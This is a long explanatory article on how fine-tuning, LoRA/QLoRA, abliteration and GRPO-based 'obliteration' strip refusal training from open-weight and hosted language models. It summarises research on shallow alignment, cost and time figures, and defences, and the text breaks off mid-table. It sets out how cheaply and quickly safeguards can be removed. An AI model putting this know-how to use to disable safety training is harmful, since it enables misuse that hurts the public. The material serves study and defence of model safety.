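# Stripping safeguards through fine-tuning and weight access

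## How safety training, fine-tuning and access to weights work

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or weapons. Stripping these safeguards means changing the model itself, by training it further or editing the numbers inside it, until it answers requests that it used to refuse. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt worded to get past the refusals, and it leaves the model unchanged.

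Much of the research dates from 2023 onward. That year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). How well a developer can guard against this depends on what access others have to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. A hosted model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API).

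### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. In symbols, the model computes p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the probability of the answer's t-th token given the request x and the answer's earlier tokens.

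In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights step by step to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting the next word in a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the model gains knowledge as a by-product. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

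Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, and it complied with 68.6% of them. The chat version, which Meta had safety-trained, complied with none.

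In safety training, developers typically train the base model on sample answers that include refusals, then use human or automated ratings to reward the answers they prefer. Some also apply safeguards earlier, in pretraining. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material out of the pretraining text for its open-weight model gpt-oss before training the model to refuse. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, with trillions of tokens compared to thousands or millions of examples.

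In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used models small enough to take apart to study how fine-tuning affects abilities learned in pretraining. In one experiment, they gave a model the ability to count how often one symbol occurs in a string, then trained it to count a different symbol. In the new training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could succeed by keeping the old counter and adding a constant. Across their tasks, they found that fine-tuning left the old ability in place and added a small transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper. The old ability returned when they removed a few weights or neurons, or when they briefly trained the model on the original kind of data again.

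These were toy models, plus a small one trained on children's stories, and none had been taught to refuse anything. The evidence for full-sized chatbots comes mostly from 2024 work by Qi and colleagues. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with an apology and the words "but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already complete a refusal, because refusals are common in ordinary text, so safety training only had to add the opening.

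A token-by-token comparison fits this account. The researchers took a set of harmful answers and measured how far the chat model's probabilities were from the base model's at each position. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun, so training has almost no error to correct on the later tokens.

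Standard safety training is still usually seen as shallow, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the shallowness of current models as established. Newer methods may go deeper. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports a divergence that stays high along the whole response. This divergence measures how far training moved the model, but it doesn't show how much work it would take to move the model back.

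### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new and usually small dataset. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with a target answer. Write θ for the model's present weights, Δθ for the change to them, uᵢ for the i-th input (with any standing instructions that go with it) and aᵢ for its target answer. The procedure then looks for the change that solves

maximise over Δθ: Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

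Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the target answers as probable as possible. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token.

Suppose a target answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The logarithms are about −6.9, −0.1 and −0.1, so the first token accounts for nearly all the loss, and training will mostly correct that token. A safety-trained model is in a similar position when someone fine-tunes it on compliant answers to harmful requests, because the opening of such an answer is improbable but the continuation is much more probable. Qi and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the loss and the resulting weight adjustments were largest at the first few positions.

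The fine-tuning objective has no term for safety, so a hospital that wants tidier discharge letters and an attacker who wants a model that doesn't refuse run the same calculation on different data. It also has no term that preserves behaviour the dataset doesn't cover, so fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the fact that much of a model's work consists of multiplying an input vector x by a matrix of weights W, to give h = Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds a second, trainable path:

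h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks a small rank r. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

A layer in GPT-3 can be 12,288 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, A and B together hold 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304, so LoRA trains one weight for every 1,536 it leaves frozen. LoRA can also skip some matrices, and Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable share of GPT-3 to about 0.01%. The file holding the changes was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

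LoRA made it possible to fine-tune a big model without big computers. Its output is a small file that people can share separately and add to their own copy of the original model, as Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) point out in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

### Three levels of access

The kind of access a developer gives to a model affects both what an attacker can do to it and how the developer can respond.

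| Access | What an attacker can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The wording of requests | Monitor use, limit it, block accounts, patch or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning API | Also the model's behaviour, through the training examples the attacker supplies | The same, and also screen the examples and test the new model before anyone uses it |
| Open weights | Everything: the weights, the internal calculations and the software around them | Publish a better version; copies already downloaded stay as they are |

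Chatting with a model doesn't change the copy on the developer's server, and the developer keeps control of it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's later release of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model.

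A fine-tuning API gives customers more access than prompting but less than open weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a private copy of the model on it, and the customer uses the result without seeing the weights. An attacker therefore controls the data and very little else. The provider can inspect the dataset, mix refusal examples into it, test the finished model and decline to serve it. These measures assume that one party controls the fine-tuning, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench*, a test suite for how well safeguards survive changes to a model. Once the weights are public, no one has that control, and the model carries only the protections the developer trained into it before release.

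People with access to open weights don't need anyone's permission to fine-tune the model on whatever they like, edit the weights directly (as in abliteration, which removes the internal signal associated with refusing) or write the first words of the model's answer themselves. They can also leave out the filters, which are separate programs that many providers run to scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A developer can publish a filter along with an open-weight model, but users can choose not to run it, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that rules about who may use a model cannot apply to something that anyone can download.

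Releasing a model's weights has real benefits, but the developer loses control of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, lists among the benefits private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent auditing. It also notes that someone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. By contrast, a provider that monitors its own servers has a chance of noticing an attack.

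### How researchers measure the result

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. Lermen and colleagues did this, and for one of their two tests they also had a person read every response and used the higher refusal count. The measure is weak because an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless.

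The harmfulness rate is based on what the answers contain. The version that Qi, Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023 uses 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 judges each answer alongside its request and gives it a harm score from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5. Other papers use other requests and judges, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

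Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to measure how much an answer would help the person asking. An automated judge decides whether the model refused, and rates from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with nothing in it. An answer rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for conviction scores 0.625.

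Souly and colleagues chose this design after trying to reproduce an earlier paper, which had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, judging responses by searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by about 0.01.

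Fine-tuning that removes refusals can also damage a model's general ability if taken too far. A high harm score is then misleading, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with settings chosen only to maximise its StrongREJECT score. The resulting model looked highly harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, had dropped from 59% to 18%. Anyone relying on it for a hard technical task would often get confident but wrong answers.

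Removing safeguards can also damage a model's capabilities, so careful studies report a capability benchmark next to the harm score. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. The damage varies with the method and the model. For jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average benchmark loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for its much stronger Opus 4.6.

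A single benchmark is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions each also fell by a tenth or more in 79% to 89% of cases. But a tampered model could still keep its MMLU-Pro score and lose its ability to write working code.

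## Ten harmful examples undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

Qi and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment on two models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The researchers built training sets of 10, 50 and 100 examples, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complied. They drew the examples from an existing safety-testing dataset, checked by hand that all of them were harmful, and made sure none overlapped with the 330 test requests. They also kept each model's system prompt the same before and after fine-tuning, so that any change in behaviour came from the training. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to the test requests from 1 to 5.

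| Model | Measure | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average harm score | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average harm score | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses nearly to the highest level measured. The rate was slightly lower with 50 examples, a difference of about six of the 330 requests. Training on the ten examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening of uploaded data didn't block them.

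Llama-2-7B-Chat needed slightly more examples. After fine-tuning on ten, which took only five gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights), half of its answers got the top harm score. The average score was 3.58, so the other half averaged about 2.2, and many of those answers were probably still refusals or close to it. Fifty examples raised the share of answers with the top score to 80.3%, and another fifty made no difference.

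These rates measure willingness, and nobody tested whether the instructions in the answers would work.

### The same result on eight models

In the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, reported a similar result for eight open-weight models from five organisations, including Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese models Baichuan 2 and InternLM. They fine-tuned the models on 100 examples, using about one hour on a single graphics processor. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful test questions, and both Llama models answered none. Afterwards, all eight answered between 98.0% and 99.5%.

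The researchers also varied the number of examples for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had safety-trained on about 100,000 examples. Fifty harmful examples took the model from 0% to 93.0%, and 100 took it to 99.5%.

Both teams tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 examples, but Yang and colleagues reported 98.5% and Qi and colleagues 80.0%. The figures differ probably mainly because Yang and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top harm score. When two people graded the fine-tuned 13B model's answers for Yang and colleagues, they put 76% in the most harmful of five grades, which is much closer to Qi and colleagues' figure.

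*Shadow Alignment* also tested the models' general ability. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, their average scores changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points, so the fine-tuning removed their refusals with little loss of general ability.

### Why the damage spreads to other requests

The fine-tuned models complied with requests unlike any in their training data. Yang and colleagues left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of the training examples and drew all 200 test questions from those three categories. When they trained on two categories of misuse instead of ten, still with 100 examples, the harm score was only about a tenth lower.

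All the training examples were in English, but the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat also answered 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from under 20% in both. The effect carried over from single questions to conversations, with the model still giving unsafe answers in the second turn of 28 of 30 test dialogues.

The most likely explanation is that the examples teach the model almost nothing about the harmful subjects themselves. Ten question-and-answer pairs can't teach a model to write malware, so it must have learned whatever it knows in pretraining. The answers in the examples all comply with the request, and fine-tuning strengthens that compliance. In Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy summary of their work, Qi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning broadly removes the guardrails and reveals behaviour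 that was already there.

This fits the toy models of Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning added a thin wrapper around an existing ability and left the ability intact. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to training by rewards. Research on reasoning suggests that such training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If the same is true of safety training, it makes refusals more likely but leaves the model able to produce harmful content. This is an inference from work on reasoning, not a direct test.

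### Shallow alignment

In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly because that training is shallow and mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The probability of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful answer) = P("Sure") × P(harmful continuation | "Sure")

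The invented numbers below compare safety training that changes only the opening with safety training that also changes the continuation.

| Model | P("Sure") | P(harmful continuation, given "Sure") | P(harmful answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Shallow safety training | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Shallow, after harmful fine-tuning of the opening | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
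| Deep safety training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Deep, after harmful fine-tuning of the opening | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Before tampering, each of the two safety-trained models gives a harmful answer less than 1% of the time. But the shallow model's safety depends on a single probability, and once that changes, the model is more harmful than the base model.

Fine-tuning also changes that probability first, because it pushes hardest on improbable tokens. The push on an option with probability p has strength 1 − p, which is 0.99 for "Sure" in the shallow model and 0.10 for the harmful continuation, so the opening gets about ten times the push. Every harmful training example pushes the opening in the same direction, so even ten examples add up quickly.

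Qi and colleagues measured the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat while training it on 100 harmful examples. The rate rose from an initial 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

They also tested the second column of the table directly, by writing the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue it. The safety-trained model gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when they wrote the first five tokens, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty. The rate rose only 5.5 percentage points between ten and forty tokens, so the model may have kept some resistance beyond its opening words.

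### Protecting the first five tokens

If the opening matters this much, then protecting the opening alone should stop most of the damage. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the fine-tuning procedure so that it resists large changes to the first tokens. They multiplied the training push on each token by a weight

w = 2σ(β × log(p_original / p_new)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p_original is the probability that the safety-trained model gave the token, p_new is the probability the model gives it now, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If training then raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, w falls to about 0.02 with β = 2, which nearly stops training from raising it further, but only to about 0.89 with β = 0.1.

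The researchers used strict limits for the first five tokens and a loose one (β = 0.1) for everything after. They then fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples:

| Procedure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% |
| Loose limit on every token | 86.2% |
| Strict limit on the first five tokens only | 4.6% |
| Strict limit on every token | 0.5% |

The strict limit on every token was the safest, but it also stopped the model from learning useful things. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 2.1% with this limit, 37.4% with the strict limit on only the first five tokens, and 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The harmful examples gave a similar result on Google's Gemma-7B, where the rate fell from 81.6% to 1.9%.

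This is the best evidence for the shallow account, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect nearly disappeared. The result depends on details of the training, however. Without a gradual start, the same limits left Llama's harmfulness rate at 29.1%. The limits also work as a defence only where the provider controls the fine-tuning.

### Making safety training deeper

The 2024 paper also offers an explanation for why safety training stays near the surface. People who write sample answers don't begin them with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Training by rewards has a similar gap, because it scores answers the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

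*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves that if a base model gives the next token a probability of at least 1 − ε, a weight change affects the next-token probabilities by at most a constant times √(2ε). With ε = 0.02 the factor √(2ε) is 0.2, and it approaches zero as the model becomes certain. But in the tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5. At that level the bound is too loose to rule anything out, so the proof describes an ideal case that real models only resemble. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that the later parts of an answer get too little of the training signal.

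Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even when up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. When forty tokens of a harmful answer came first, the new model gave a harmful continuation in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. On a benchmark of general helpfulness, it beat a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

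It did much less well against harmful fine-tuning. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the deeper model's harmfulness rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. So the shallowness of the refusals accounts for part of the weakness, and perhaps for most of the speed with which fine-tuning removes them, but more training can still remove deeper refusals. The researchers had no access to Meta's safety-training data, so they had to add their examples to a finished model, which they think is less effective than including them from the start.

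Later work has found other ways to deepen safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly each one suppressed the tokens of an unsafe answer. Suppression averaged 9.0 between token positions 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 after standard training. It was also harder to get a harmful answer from the models by writing its opening for them.

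*ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request before it decides how to answer. The effect of the safety training builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so this method mostly moves the critical point to a later, less exposed position.

Making safety training reach deeper into an answer may also be the wrong aim. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that a harmful passage can make the rest of an answer harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, because the model tends to continue whatever it has just written. The paper argues that models need training to recover from a harmful passage at any position in the answer.

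A model's internal activations may indicate that its answer is harmful even as it continues writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations partway through harmful answers and found only a weak signal of harm at the ordinary words of the answer. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the activations at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run.

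Much of the direct evidence for the shallow account comes from small models released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it is weaker evidence about the far larger models of 2026.

### Other explanations

The shallow account concerns where in an answer the safety training acts, while other explanations concern where in the model it sits or how firmly it is embedded. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists several of these explanations, including the refusal direction, and describes truly deep alignment as an open challenge.

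One explanation is that refusals depend on very few weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in the Llama 2 chat models matter for safety but not for general ability. Removing those weights destroyed the models' safety but left their usefulness intact. If safety depends on so few weights, a small amount of fine-tuning could plausibly disrupt it.

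That suggests defending a model by finding its safety-related part and keeping fine-tuning away from it. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a part exists in a form that a defender could use. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base version's weights from the safety-trained version's and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned on useful and on harmful data and measured how much of each resulting weight change lay along those directions.

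The changes from useful and harmful training overlapped with these directions about equally. Keeping only the part of a change that lay along them made both kinds of training more effective. The researchers also trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical ability, which fell faster than when they removed random directions. They concluded that these are simply the directions to which the model is most sensitive, whatever it is learning.

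Both findings can be true, since refusals may depend on a small number of weights even though the training that breaks them changes weights throughout the model. But the later result makes the defence look much less promising. The question is still open in October 2026, when *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) tries to create the missing separation by expressing the weights in a different form before fine-tuning.

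Another explanation is forgetting. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. The model has learned to compress an enormous pretraining set and a tiny safety set. The theory predicts that further training changes the compression of each set in inverse relation to its size, so compression of the safety set worsens far more and the model drifts back towards its pretraining behaviour. The researchers call this elasticity, and in their experiments it was stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. They acknowledge that the theory rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and that they haven't tested it over the whole course of training.

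Elasticity suggests that adding more safety training of the usual kind might not help developers much. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models that had more safety data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster under harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did help somewhat, but they were a different kind of safety data, not just more of it.

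Forgetting alone probably can't explain the ten-example result. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, but much less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. If any change to the weights were enough, both kinds of data should do about the same damage. Harmful examples also train the model directly to comply with harmful requests.

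## Llama 2-Chat 70B stripped for under $200, and what it costs now

The open-weight model that Qi and colleagues stripped in 2023 had about seven billion weights. In October of that year, Lermen and colleagues did the same to Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was ten times larger and had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used one graphics processor (GPU) and spent less than $200, including generating the training data.

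The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 783 harmful requests in seven categories, such as hacking, hate and misinformation. The original model refused 744 of them (95%) and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). They also tried 103 requests about copyrighted material, a subject they had left out of the training data. With those included, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate was 1.9%.

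A simple jailbreak prompt was much less effective than fine-tuning. With this prompt, on another set of 520 requests, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of the time, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

The model's general ability hardly changed. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on a commonsense test rose from 0.82 to 0.83. The method also worked on Mixtral, a model from the company Mistral, and lowered its MMLU score from 0.683 to 0.676. The refusal counts show that the stripped models answered, but not that the answers were correct.

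### Why one GPU was enough

Ordinary fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model doesn't fit on one GPU, because the computer has to store each weight along with its current adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) cites more than 780 gigabytes for a Llama model with 65 billion weights. That is about 12 bytes per weight, and enough to fill ten 80-gigabyte GPUs.

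LoRA removes most of this overhead by training only a small add-on, but the frozen weights still have to be in memory. At the usual 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.

Quantisation shrinks the weights by storing each one with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of fewer possible values. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, eight bits allow 256 and four bits allow 16. Lermen and colleagues used eight bits for Llama, which brought the memory needed to about 70 to 80 gigabytes. Four bits would have required at least 35 gigabytes.

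Rounded weights are hard to train directly. If a weight can only take values 0.01 apart and a training step tries to move it by 0.0001, rounding puts it back where it started, and the model learns nothing. LoRA avoids this by keeping the rounded weights fixed and training only the add-on, which stays at higher precision. This combination of rounding and LoRA, often called QLoRA, made it possible to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on one rented GPU.

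### What the researchers withheld

Lermen and colleagues didn't release the stripped model because people could have misused it. They also withheld the training data and the exact method to make the work harder to repeat. They published the results and urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. They thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse, but that later models would probably be much more dangerous.

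Withholding the details probably did little to delay others. The techniques were standard, and other people were working on the same problem. Meta released Llama 3 70B in 2024, and someone published a high-quality stripped version 20 days later, according to Volkov.

### Computing time and money

Volkov works at Palisade Research, as did two of the three researchers on the Llama 2 experiment. Using QLoRA and faster software, he stripped the safeguards from Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time for the 70B model to about 30 minutes. Stripping the 8B model on a free cloud service took 30 minutes.

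Volkov describes a steep drop in the time needed to strip a model's safeguards, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The evidence for the earlier years is thin. He estimated the 2022 figure by scaling up the time another project took to fine-tune a much smaller model for ordinary use, and the 2023 figure came from private communication. In October 2023, Yang and colleagues stripped smaller models in about an hour on one GPU.

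He also compares models by ability rather than size. Llama 65B, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 3.8B all score about 68 on MMLU, although Phi-3 is 17 times smaller than Llama 65B. The fall in computing time therefore comes partly from smaller models becoming more capable and partly from better fine-tuning methods.

Part of the fall in price from $200 to $2.50 is because the $200 included making the training data, while Volkov's prices cover only the GPU. He reused two datasets from earlier Palisade work, one with about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and the other with about 18,000.

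Data was the larger cost for hosted models too. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) put the full cost of removing GPT-4's safeguards at under $245. About $180 of that went on having undergraduates write harmful requests, generating answers to them and discarding the harmless answers. Fine-tuning made up the other $63, which the researchers estimated because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

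Money was hardly an obstacle even in 2023. Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. An attacker still needed some data and the skill to use it.

### GRP-Obliteration needs one request and no answers

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that they had stripped the safeguards from fifteen open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights, using a single harmful request for each. The request was unlabelled, meaning that nobody wrote an answer for the model to copy.

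Russinovich and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reward-based training method that developers normally use to improve a model. The model writes several answers to a request, and a second model scores each one. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more probable. If four answers score 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.2, so training favours only the last one. The researchers gave higher scores to answers that complied with the harmful request in detail. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which helped preserve its other abilities.

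The request was fairly mild and didn't mention violence or illegal activity, but the effect spread much further. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from answering 13% of the requests in a test covering 44 categories of harm to answering 93%. Its StrongREJECT score rose from almost zero to only 0.46, so many of the answers were probably weak.

The training also made Google's Gemma 3 12B rate requests as less harmful. Its average harmfulness rating for 100 requests, on a scale from 0 to 9, fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and it rated 93 of them lower than before.

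To compare methods, the researchers multiplied the share of harmful requests answered by the share of general ability retained. Training on one request scored 79%, training on a full set scored 81%, and abliteration scored 69%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to abliteration, because the researchers tested abliterated copies that other people had made and published. Two of those copies scored about 24% on MMLU, roughly the result of guessing on its four-option questions.

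Russinovich and colleagues give no price or running time, and they withheld their code. The method still takes expertise, since they tuned the settings for each family of models and used a commercial model as the judge. Microsoft (2026) wrote in a blog post that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments, and advised teams to retest a model's safety, along with its capabilities, after adapting it.

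### Skill

Stripping safeguards now takes less skill than the research papers alone would suggest, because people have turned the methods into ready-made tools. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a free tool to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of their article. The stripped model answered questions about ricin that the original refused. The article doesn't describe the computer or give the model's size, which matters because large models need far more memory.

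Alice, the AI safety company that worked with the newspaper on its tests, published more detailed figures in *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026). Orr stripped the safeguards from six models with 8 to 30 billion weights on one consumer machine, in under an hour in total. The five with ordinary safety training went from answering 5.8% of 110 harmful requests to answering 98.0%. Alice has a commercial interest in the problem and used the same tool as the newspaper, so the two results are not independent. But Microsoft's Russinovich (2026) also says in *Fool's Gold* that abliteration takes minutes on consumer hardware.

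Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that stripping a model's safeguards used to take someone more informed and persistent. The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which would be much faster than the 20 days that Llama 3 70B took in 2024.

Most users don't need even that much skill, because one skilled person can do the work and share the result. Volkov's add-on for Llama 3 is a file of less than 100 megabytes.

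Very large models take more computing to fine-tune. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from Constellation, Brown University and other institutions spent less than $500 on computing to fine-tune Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight model, for a safety evaluation in April 2026. The account is second-hand, but the amount is plausible for a model much larger than Llama 2-Chat 70B.

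The table puts the figures in order. The research figures come from preprints, which are papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review.

| Date | Model | Money | Time | Skill and equipment | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, including data | Not given | Own dataset and fine-tuning; one GPU | Preprint, Lermen and colleagues |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (hosted, size not public) | Under $245, mostly for data | Not given | Students wrote the requests; no GPU needed for the fine-tuning | Preprint, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* |
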